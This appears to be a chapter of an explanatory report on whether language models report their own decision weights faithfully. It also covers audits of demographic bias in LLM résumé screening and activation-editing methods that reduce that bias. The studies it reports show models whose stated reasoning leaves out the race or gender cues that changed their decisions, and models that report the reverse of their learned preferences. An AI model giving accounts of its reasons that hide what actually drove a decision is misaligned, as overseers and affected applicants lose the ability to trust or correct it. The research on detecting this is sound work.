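In a further experiment, Plunkett and colleagues directly tested whether the benefit of the training on accurate reports transfers to preferences that a model already had.

The researchers paired 100 characters with 100 kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, none of which had appeared in the fine-tuning. The models made 100 choices for each character, based on the preferences they already attributed to that character, and the researchers estimated the weights by regression as before. They then compared these weights with the models' reports before and after training on accurate reports about all 100 original characters.

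The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the overall improvement is 0.21 to 0.35, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Training on planted weights improved the accuracy of reports about unplanted weights roughly as much as it did for planted ones.

It is less clear what the models learned, because the comparison no longer uses random weights, which common sense can't predict. A model's choices for Jean Valjean presumably follow common sense about cereal and about poor men in nineteenth-century France. If someone then asks the model for the weights, the same common sense will produce a fairly accurate answer. The model could give that answer without any access to how it chose, and so could an outsider.

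This common-sense confound affects any test of self-report on ordinary decisions. A lending model's report that it relies mainly on credit record and income is probably accurate, but someone who had never seen the model could guess the same thing. One safeguard is to have a different model guess the weights, then count only how much more accurate the self-report is than that guess.

Some of the improvement could also come from the model learning how the rating scale works. The model has to report how heavily it weighted each feature, from −100 to 100, but the prompt does not explain that a negative number means "less is better". A model that avoids sugary cereal might report 80 for sugar, meaning that sugar matters a lot, when its choices imply −80. Examples of correct reports would teach it the convention, which would make its reports more accurate without giving it any more knowledge of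 its own choices.

A model that reports more accurately on its choices about cereal may still fail to report an influence like that of religion on the loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Common sense would not help the model identify that influence, and may even suggest that religion has no effect.

### Knowing a preference without consulting it

A report can accurately describe a decision process without depending on it. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might teach a model to pick large condos for him and, separately, to store the fact that he likes large condos. The model could then report his preference using only the stored fact. Plunkett and colleagues call this *cached self-knowledge* and consider it a possible alternative to introspection.

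Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the general problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It happens when an experimenter's intervention changes both a model's internal process and its report, but the report does not depend on the process. They compare it to a person who reads that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and correctly assumes the same is true of themselves. That person knows something true about their own thinking without having observed it.

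Training cannot store a fact for every situation a model will meet, so in unfamiliar situations the model's reports are more likely to stay accurate if they depend on the decision process than if they rely on stored facts.

Training a model on correct self-reports can produce a bypass, where the reports are accurate but don't depend on the process they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained a model to report signals from its own activations. Its reports followed the signals well when they varied naturally, but poorly when the researchers changed them directly. Adding such changes to the training fixed most of the problem. The rise from about 0.5 to 0.75 in GPT-4o's reports therefore shows that they became more accurate, but not that they depend on the process that makes the choices.

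### Accurate choices long before accurate reports

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's parameters, so nobody outside the company can look for the process directly. Atkinson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, to choose for 100 characters, again without any examples of reports. Training left the original parameters fixed and changed only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to each layer.

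Before this training, every model except the smallest reported its weights more accurately than chance, and larger models were more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues attribute this to the models using common sense in both their choices and their reports, which is the confound described above.

During training, models of all five sizes learned to choose well, with a decision performance of about 0.9. But their reports became less faithful as their choices moved away from common sense, and only the 32-billion-parameter model's faithfulness began to return to its initial, moderate level.

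With better training settings, the recovery was much stronger. Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, the largest model's decision performance rose a little, from 0.82 to 0.92, while its faithfulness rose much more, from 0.25 to 0.83, with no training on reports in between. Each step used 32 choices, so the model had trained on about 32,000 choices at the earlier point and 96,000 at the later one.

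An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the model could not report its preferences, even though its choices were already good. This makes negative results from short training runs harder to interpret. Longer training might conceivably have changed GPT-3's score of zero on ArticulateRules, but the set-ups differ too much to say more.

The 0.83 shows what is possible rather than what is typical, because Atkinson and colleagues were looking for a faithful model to study. To find the better settings, they tried 15 random combinations and kept the one with the highest average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps.

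The delay does not occur in every model either. The researchers ran 15 configurations of Google's Gemma-4 models and found both good choices and high faithfulness only at 31 billion parameters. In those runs, the two scores rose together. In the other runs with good choices, faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below. Qwen3's early collapse also disappeared when the model could reason in text before answering, though the team checked this in only one run. Most current systems reason before they answer, so the long delay between choosing and reporting may be less common in practice than these results suggest.

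### Reports that point the wrong way

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative faithfulness. They chose well but tended to report the opposite of the preferences their choices showed. For example, a model might keep picking noisy hotels for Prometheus but report that he likes quiet.

A model that had no information about its learned weights and fell back on common sense would score about zero, because the weights are random and common sense is as likely to agree with them as to contradict them. Reports that score reliably below zero must contain information about the learned weights. Training on choices must therefore have affected these models' reports, but with the direction reversed.

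Atkinson and colleagues do not claim to know why, but they offer a clue from the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers that process text in order. When they trained all 40 layers, the model's reports of its preferences were inaccurate. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, the reports were far more accurate. Training only later layers gave scores near or below zero. They tentatively suggest that training can store a preference in two places, an early one that supports accurate reports and a late one that does not, and that the smaller models have only the late one.

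Results from the largest model were similar. The researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another and recorded the layers at which the model's choices and reports changed. The model has 64 layers, and the change came five or six layers earlier in the faithful version than in the unfaithful one. The researchers suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can only use preferences that are available by a certain layer. They cannot explain why longer training moves the preferences to earlier layers.

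### Comparing the two computations

If a model uses the same parts of its network to choose and to report, its report is more likely to depend on what drives its choices. Atkinson and colleagues turned this idea into a measure that doesn't use the content of the report.

The team took the 32-billion-parameter model at 1,000 and at 3,000 steps and added a second, much smaller adapter to each, training both adapters on the same data to choose for one new character. They kept the 32 pairs in which both versions chose well but only the one built on the later model reported faithfully. They then switched each small adapter on gradually and used gradients to estimate how much every part of it contributed to the model's answer, once for choices and once for reports.

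Each task gives a long list of contributions, and *attribution similarity* is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Suppose an adapter had only three parts, which contributed 3, 1 and 0 to a choice. If they contributed 6, 2 and 0 to a report, the similarity would be 1, because the proportions match. If only the third part contributed to the report, the similarity would be 0.

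Faithful models averaged 0.34 and unfaithful ones 0.08, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reports and choices. In the unfaithful ones, it mattered most at layer 38 for reports but at layer 49 for choices, which is consistent with the preference appearing too late to affect the report.

Gradients only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

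These results are good evidence that choosing and reporting share more machinery in the faithful group. They are weaker evidence about any particular model, because scores varied widely among the faithful models (standard deviation 0.26) and the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of faithfulness, but not a low score as strong evidence against it.

The measure might also partly reflect some other difference between checkpoints, because all the faithful models came from one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones from another. The researchers also compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint alone, which avoids this problem. Characters with higher attribution similarity had more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

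If the model stores Macbeth's taste for large condos once and uses it both to choose and to report, attribution similarity will be high. The report and the choice then have a common cause, which is what Atkinson and colleagues set out to detect. But the model might still not observe its own decision as it happens, which is the stronger ability that Singh and colleagues have in mind. An auditor may not need that ability, as long as the stored preference keeps driving the decisions.

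### From hotels to loan applications

Each option in these experiments is a list of five labelled numbers, and the request for a report names all five, so the model only has to give a weight for each. A loan application written in free text has no such list, and an auditor will not ask about a sentence mentioning the applicant's congregation unless they suspect it matters.

The planted rules are also exactly linear. A character who dislikes noise dislikes it equally in cheap and expensive hotels, but a lender might care about savings only when an applicant's income is low. No single weight for savings would describe the lender's rule, so even an honest report in this format would be partly wrong.

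A correlation across features also detects small influences poorly. In the toy loan screener, moving from the lowest to the highest value adds 40 points for credit record, 30 for income, 20 for time in the job, 10 for savings and 1 for the congregation. If a model reported weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, they would have a correlation above 0.999 with the true weights, even though the report would omit the congregation, the influence the auditor was looking for. Influences this small are also rare in the experiments. The congregation counts for 2.5% as much as the credit record, and if the random weights were drawn evenly, only about 10 of the 500 planted weights would be that small compared with the largest weight for the same character.

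The fictitious characters probably matter less, because Plunkett and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the model making its own choices and got similar results. They still describe the set-up as somewhat artificial and are extending it to more realistic domains.

The choices are also not socially sensitive. Nothing in a model's training discourages it from reporting that Prometheus enjoys noise, but training may discourage it from reporting that race or religion influenced a decision. Researchers disagree about why models leave such influences out. They could test for this effect with the same design by making religion one of five features in a loan application, giving it a random weight, and checking whether models report that weight less accurately than an equally large weight on savings.

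## Résumé screening with company details added

In hiring tests, researchers don't plant the weight a model gives to race or gender. They can only change the name on a résumé and count how often the model recommends an interview, and the count may depend on what else is in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that race and gender made almost no difference when the prompt was short. When they added a page about the employer, models favoured Black and female candidates. None of the reasoning they checked mentioned race or gender.

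### Short cases and instructions against bias

Earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction could remove most of this kind of bias. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from that year, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write templates for 96 decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and kept the 70 that were well formed. Each template describes a person in about a paragraph, with blanks for age, race and gender, and asks a question where "yes" is the good outcome for that person. Filling the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 questions. In a second version, a name signalled race and gender.

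The researchers recorded the model's probability of answering yes, *p*, and compared groups by log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If a 60-year-old white man had a 50% chance of a yes, a difference of +1 for another group would mean a 73% chance. They chose log odds because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a model that already approves 95% of applicants can't approve many more, however strongly it favours a group.

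Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men and every non-white group over white people, and it disfavoured people over 60. The race effects were smaller when only a name signalled race. A few added sentences removed most of the bias. The two most effective instructions were that discrimination is illegal and that the model should ignore the demographic details. They lowered the average bias score to about 0.15, and the new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the originals.

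Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer inputs, such as résumés, might give different results.

### Adding an employer

Karvonen and Marks used 120 real résumés from information technology, leaving out nine very long ones in most runs. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias: a short legal reminder, a rule against discrimination in either direction adapted from Tamkin and colleagues' wording, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about equal opportunity.

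For the realistic version, they told the model that the job was a mid-level role at Meta, General Motors or Palantir, and added text about the company's culture from its careers page. The Meta and Palantir prompts also gave locations. In some runs they added a selectivity constraint, telling the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% because the company had more than 200 applications for 10 interviews.

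The table shows results for yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap, no company | Gap, Meta text | Interview rate, no company | Interview rate, Meta text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
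| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |

Mistral, an open model from the French company Mistral, ended with the largest gap. It rose from about 2 points to just over 11, which the paper's text rounds down to 11. Gemma-3 12B started with almost no gap and changed slightly more than Mistral did. The three commercial models at the bottom of the table reached 6 to 9 points. Women also gained over men, usually by less.

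The averages hide large differences between instructions. With the wording that ruled out discrimination in either direction, Mistral's gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three wordings. But Gemini's gap with that wording was nearly 11 points, its second largest. An employer who found the best instruction for one model could not assume it would work for another.

### Stricter models and larger gaps

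The company text also made every model stricter, which could explain part of the change. In the toy loan screener, a cue worth one point changed more decisions when more applicants scored near the threshold. Gemma-2 interviewed 95% of candidates in the simple version, so a slight preference for Black candidates could have produced only a small gap in interview rates. Among the four open models, the two whose interview rates fell most also developed by far the largest gaps. The Meta text may have partly exposed a preference that the models already had.

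Strictness probably isn't the whole explanation, at least for Claude 4 Sonnet. With one instruction and no company text, it interviewed 82% of candidates and the gap was 1.4 points. With another instruction and the Meta text, it again interviewed 82%, but the gap was 7.5 points. However, equal interview rates don't guarantee that the same number of candidates were near the threshold. Comparing log odds, as Tamkin and colleagues did, would help distinguish a stronger preference from a stricter standard.

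When a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates for all three companies. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the gaps came from the diversity language on Meta's careers page, such as its call for "as many different voices as we can get". They deleted the whole section on accessibility and engagement and repeated the test on the three commercial models, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

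That makes the diversity section an unlikely cause, but the remaining text was not entirely neutral. It still included principles such as "Serve everyone" and the instructions against bias. One of those instructions warns against arbitrary requirements that might exclude protected groups, which could lead a model to be more generous to some candidates. The experiment doesn't show which part of the added material mattered. None of the prompts had a detailed job description, which Karvonen and Marks acknowledge as a departure from real screening.

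### Reasoning before the answer

Karvonen and Marks then asked the commercial models for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer. They report that this eliminated the racial gap and that adding the selectivity constraint brought it back. The results for individual models, again in percentage points, are less uniform.

| Model | Yes or no, Meta text | Reasoning first, Meta text | Reasoning first, Meta text and selectivity |
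|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.9 (version 4) | 2.7 (version 3.5) | 7.7 (version 3.5) |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Gemini fits the description well. More than half of GPT-4o's racial gap remained when it reasoned, and selectivity added little to it, although the gender gap rose from 3.8 to 7.8 points. The Claude figures come from two models because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the selectivity constraint. Reasoning reduced the racial gap in this setting, but an employer could not have relied on it when few candidates could be interviewed.

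### Sixty-three résumés with changed decisions

The researchers next searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They checked the conditions in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown a statistically significant gap, and found no mention of either. But a two-sentence justification has room for only the main reasons, so the omission of a minor factor is weak evidence of concealment.

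They therefore ran a closer test on Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering. They relaxed the constraint to 20 interviews for more than 200 applications, and the model accepted 39% of candidates. Its interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the demographic signal. They again found no reasoning that acknowledged race or gender as a factor.

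In the paper's printed example, the model read the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, it credited the candidate with about 20 years of experience, leadership and an engineering degree, and listed a military background and an unpolished résumé as weaknesses. It decided that Williams's skills were transferable and made her "interview-worthy despite some format issues", but that Baker's format and background "might not put him in the top tier".

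Each account is reasonable by itself and cites real details from the résumé. The model gives the same weaknesses different weight in different responses, and a person reading only Baker's rejection could not tell that the weight had changed.

Some of the 63 changes may be due to chance, but chance alone would not produce a consistent gap of 10 points, so demographics must have affected some of the decisions. The absence of mentions also limits how often the model could have been citing demographics. If it had cited them for 5% of such résumés, the probability of finding no mentions among 63 would be 0.95⁶³, or about 4%. Five percent is lower than the rate of about one in eight at which Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in the loan experiment, though the two experiments used different tasks and ways of counting.

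### Audits from 2026

More recent studies often find effects in the same direction, but usually smaller ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of made-up candidates for real job postings, with the two candidates in each pair differing only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white candidates. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

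Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in both studies, had a gap of 0.4 points for Gao and colleagues and 8.4 points with the Meta text. Gao and colleagues' prompts included the employer's name and location but no culture text or selectivity constraint, so a company name alone may not be enough to produce a large gap. The studies also used different candidates and instructions, and only an experiment that adds one detail at a time could show which difference matters. Arcuschin and colleagues later used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks in an automated search for influences that models do not mention, and found effects of 3 to 5 points in newer models that reasoned before answering.

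Random variation can also hide an effect. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate 572 résumés on seven criteria, and a formula combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Demographic cues did not significantly change the scores or rankings. But when the researchers ran the models again on identical résumés, an average of 30% of the top-five places changed for Luna and 18% for Sol. With that much variation, their test could easily have missed a small bias. They did detect demographic effects of up to 0.37 points in Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text and gives almost the same score each time.

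Instructions against bias have still not reliably removed gender bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when screening Japanese-format résumés, even when told to disregard name and gender. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them, and neither of two prompt-based remedies worked.

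### Colleges instead of names

An employer might try to solve the problem by removing names. To test this, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly white students. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta.

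With the Meta text, all four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The average gap was about 2.5 points for Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B, and 7.6 points for Gemma-3 12B and Mistral.

The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing, but they acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse, a men's college, also signals gender. The researchers' best evidence that race was involved comes from changing the models' internal activations. They used a separate dataset to find an activation pattern associated with race. When they neutralised this pattern while the models read the résumés, the gap between colleges shrank.

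### Shifting activations to a midpoint

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If the average activation differs between prompts about Black people and prompts about white people, the difference defines a direction that partly encodes race. *Affine concept editing* moves every activation to the same position along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

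Karvonen and Marks found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic templates. For one attribute and one layer, the method works as follows:

1. Average the activations for each of the two groups, which gives the means *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation *σ*, plus a tiny constant *ε* that prevents division by zero: *d* = (*r*₊ − *r*₋) / (*σ* + *ε*). This step is called *whitening*. It stops numbers that vary widely for all inputs from dominating the result.
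3. Scale the result to length 1: *u* = *d* / |*d*|.
4. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction: *b* = ½ (*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*).
5. While the model is running, replace each activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with group means of (4, 2) and (2, 1) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The difference between the means is (2, 1). Whitening turns it into (1, 2), because the second number varies less and so separates the groups more clearly. Scaling gives *u* = (1, 2)/√5, and the midpoint is *b* = 6/√5. An activation of (5, 1) lies at 7/√5 along this direction, slightly above the midpoint, so the last step changes it to (4.8, 0.6). The same step moves every other activation to 6/√5, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart at that layer.

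The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and every token. They had first tried setting the component along each direction to zero, but this badly impaired the Gemma-3 models. The table shows the racial gap before and after the midpoint version. Negative numbers mean the model favoured white candidates or candidates from the mostly white colleges.

| Model | Names, Meta text | Colleges, Meta text | Names, General Motors text and selectivity |
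|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 |

Every average gap fell below 2.5 points, the limit that Karvonen and Marks report. With individual instructions, some gaps in Gemma-3 12B were larger, at 4.5 points for colleges and 5.4 points for gender. Both figures come from only about 220 decisions per group, so chance could explain some of the excess.

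The method had little effect on general ability in three of the models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 and 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B. The drop was larger for Gemma-3 12B, at 3.7 points.

### Who gains when the gap closes

Moving the activations to a midpoint did not bring the interview rates to the midpoint of their original values. With the Meta text, Mistral interviewed 34% of white candidates and 46% of Black candidates before the intervention, and 33% of each afterwards. The gap closed almost entirely because the rate for Black candidates fell. Gemma-3 12B interviewed 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the intervention, and 67% of each afterwards.

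Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that cannot fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Raising its rate for white candidates to match its rate for Black candidates would have increased the overall rate by about 5 points, but the overall rate rose by more than 13. The intervention evidently also made this model more lenient, which would matter to an employer with few interviews to offer.

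This side effect also complicates the college result. The direction might include other things that the models associate with the names, such as social class. Disturbing the model in a way unrelated to race could also narrow a gap. Neutralising a random direction of the same size would help to rule this out. Even so, it would be surprising for a general disturbance to nearly eliminate the gap in four models and three settings, and race remains the most natural explanation.

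### A race subspace that depended on the template

A similar attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, generalised much less well. They studied two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Each university applicant had a name, a grade average, a number of clubs and a number of recommendation letters. Each job applicant had a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals.

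Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, unlike the larger models above. Nguyen and Tan measured the bias by pairing the same qualifications with names from four racial groups and comparing the decisions. Their score is 100 times the average standard deviation of those decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score from 13.5 to 19.6 for admissions, and several other instructions made it reject nearly everyone.

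To find where the model represented race, they used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a set of directions, or subspace, that carries the influence of the applicant's name. They took the activations for two applicants, a target *t* and a source *s*, and replaced the part of the target's activation that lies in the subspace:

*H*(*t*)′ = *P*⊥ *H*(*t*) + *P* *H*(*s*)

Here *P* keeps only the part inside the subspace and *P*⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace so that the swap produces the decision the model would have made if the target had the source's name. The best subspace in Gemma achieved this 85% of the time. Replacing each applicant's race component with the average over all groups then reduced the admissions score from 13.5 to 5.8.

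Nguyen and Tan then tried the subspace from the original admissions task in three other settings.

| New setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Bulleted list instead of running text | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

Only the first result is a clear success. With the bulleted list, the model ended up accepting about 4% of applicants, which left little room for acceptance rates to differ between groups. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation reduced the score almost as much, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race subspace. In LLaMA, the method did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

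Surprisingly, switching from admissions to hiring mattered less than switching to bullet points. One possible reason is that the search found how race affected the decision at one layer and one position in a particular template. Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from a difference between groups, regardless of the decision, and averaged over templates on many topics. They also applied the directions at every layer and token, and to larger models. Any of these differences could explain why their method generalised better, since neither study varied them one at a time.

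### Removing an influence without describing the rule

Karvonen and Marks knew about the earlier failure and took their directions from synthetic templates partly to test generalisation. The result is a success for a white-box tool, because a method fitted to those templates worked on real résumés with company text, and directions learned from explicit demographic signals also worked when the signal was a college.

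Tamkin and colleagues wrote the template inputs and knew which group each one described. However, there was no planted rule, because nobody trained a model to decide in a particular way. The experiment therefore shows transfer from artificial inputs to realistic ones within the same model, but not that a tool that works on a model with a planted rule will also work on a model without one.

The method also could not have alerted an auditor to an influence that nobody had thought of, because someone has to suspect race and label examples by race before they can calculate a direction. Neutralising that direction does not show how much a candidate's experience or degree counts, or why Mistral treated the same name differently once Meta was the employer.

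Karvonen and Marks did make a preliminary attempt at detection. They used gradients to estimate which sparse autoencoder features affected the choice between yes and no in the simple version, where the models looked unbiased. Models with more race- and gender-related features among the influential ones seemed to become more biased once company details were added. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they warn that the pattern could be due to chance. When they tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail, the results were inconsistent.

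## Demographic weights in hiring decisions across 29 models

Karvonen and Marks could reduce the influence of race without learning what else a model's hiring decisions depended on. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, used regression to estimate the weights of qualifications and demographics together. Researchers had already used regression to recover planted linear weights, but nobody had planted any weights in this case.

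### Candidates with known qualifications

The researchers took 177 occupations, covering nearly half of US employment, from public labour statistics. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates, each with a known number of years of education and work experience, a grade average and a level from 0 to 7 on each of five general skills. Where the occupation called for technology skills, a candidate had either all of them or none. They drew these values at random from distributions suited to the occupation, then used GPT-4o to help turn them into ordinary-looking résumés that described the general skills in bullet points under past jobs.

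Each résumé came in eight versions, one for every combination of gender (male or female), race (Black or white) and disability (reported or not). A short block near the top stated all three. For each occupation, the researchers drew 400 random pairs of different candidates. Each model read the job requirements and both résumés and answered "1" or "2", which gave 70,800 choices per model.

Nine of the 29 models were only *pre-trained*, meaning they had learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. The other 20 had also gone through *post-training*, later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Wang and colleagues refer to post-training as "alignment".

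The two candidates in a pair usually differed in both qualifications and demographics, so these are not counterfactual pairs. But because the researchers assigned demographics independently of qualifications, a regression can separate the two. It has this form:

ln(*P*(choose *i*) / *P*(choose *j*)) = Σ *β*_d Δ*d* + Σ *δ*_k Δ*x*_k + *λ* Δ*p*

Here Δ*d* is the difference between candidates *i* and *j* on a demographic feature, Δ*x*_k is their difference on a qualification, and Δ*p* is the difference in their order on the page. Each *β* is a *log discrimination ratio*. In the 20 post-trained models, *β* for women was 0.119, which corresponds to a ratio of e^0.119, or about 1.13. If a man and a woman had the same qualifications, the models would choose the woman about 13% more often than the man, or about 53% of the time against 47%.

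| Group | Log discrimination ratio | Chosen, relative to comparison group | Equivalent in education | Equivalent in work experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.119 | 13% more often | 12 months | 2.7 months |
| Black | 0.079 | 8% more often | 8 months | 1.8 months |
| Disabled | −0.066 | 6% less often | −7 months | −1.5 months |

The paper expresses the effects in years of education, which makes them sound fairly large. A year of work experience counted more than four times as much as a year of education (0.52 compared with 0.12), so the effects look smaller in the last column, which is calculated from the same estimates.

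All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Disabled candidates faced an average penalty of 6%, but some models favoured them. The estimates depend on the statistical method. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave the same directions as the regression but a racial effect of 0.033 instead of 0.079.

### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compared the models with a meta-analysis of 169 experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. For this comparison, they estimated each model's effects separately and then averaged them, which changes the figures slightly.

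| Group | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 4% more positive responses | chosen 13% more often |
| Black | 32% fewer positive responses | chosen 9% more often |
| Disabled | 41% fewer positive responses | chosen 6% less often |

The directions of the effects are easier to compare than their sizes, because an employer can invite both applicants or neither, while each model had to choose exactly one. The comparison also depends on which human study is used. A large experiment at Fortune 500 companies, which Gao and colleagues used as the template for their audit, found that Black applicants received only about 9% fewer responses. The models' racial effect is about as large as the one in that study, but in the opposite direction.

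The models' preference for women and minorities may not hold in other countries or with other cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that, on résumés with Singaporean cultural markers, models gave better outcomes to men with Chinese or Caucasian markers than to women with Malay or Indian ones.

### What post-training added

Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions to find out where the effects came from. After post-training, the advantage for women was 396% larger, the advantage for Black candidates 413% larger and the penalty for disability 152% larger. Post-training accounted for about 80% of the final advantages for women and Black candidates, and about 60% of the disability penalty. Gao and colleagues had also suspected post-training, but their only reason was that newer models favoured different groups from an older one.

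Qualifications gained weight too:

| Feature | Weight before post-training | Weight after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Grade average (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
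| All technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

In this type of regression, a model that chooses almost at random has small weights for everything. The regression predicted the pre-trained models' choices no better than a coin toss, so they were choosing almost at random. If post-training had only taught them to do the task consistently, every weight would have risen by the same factor.

Much of the increase fits that explanation. Being female was worth about 3.3 months of work experience before post-training and about 3.8 afterwards. The disability penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6, even though its effect on choices more than doubled, because the effect of experience grew even more. These ratios are rough, since the pre-trained weights are small and imprecise. The absolute effect matters more for applicants, because employers use post-trained models, which treat the groups differently.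 But the comparison gives less reason to think that post-training specifically taught models to pay attention to race or gender.

It also doesn't identify which part of post-training is responsible. The researchers looked for clues in Olmo-3, a model family whose developer, AI2, publishes its training data. They examined 110,295 safety-related examples, about 5% of one post-training dataset. Disability came up in 4.6% of these examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. Examples that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race. This could explain why disabled candidates gained no advantage, but nobody tested it by retraining the model on a more balanced dataset.

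### Why race has no single weight

The regression so far assumes that race adds the same amount to every candidate's chances. Wang and colleagues then let the weight of each qualification differ between groups. The table shows the sums of their estimates for post-trained models.

| Candidate | Weight of general skills (one standard deviation) | Weight of one year of work experience |
|---|---|---|
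| White man, no disability | 0.19 | 0.513 |
| White woman, no disability | 0.32 | 0.534 |
| Black man, no disability | 0.31 | 0.522 |
| White man, disability | 0.33 | 0.505 |

Skills counted over 60% more for a candidate in any one of the three groups than for a white man without a disability. The differences for work experience were much smaller, and disabled candidates received slightly less credit for it.

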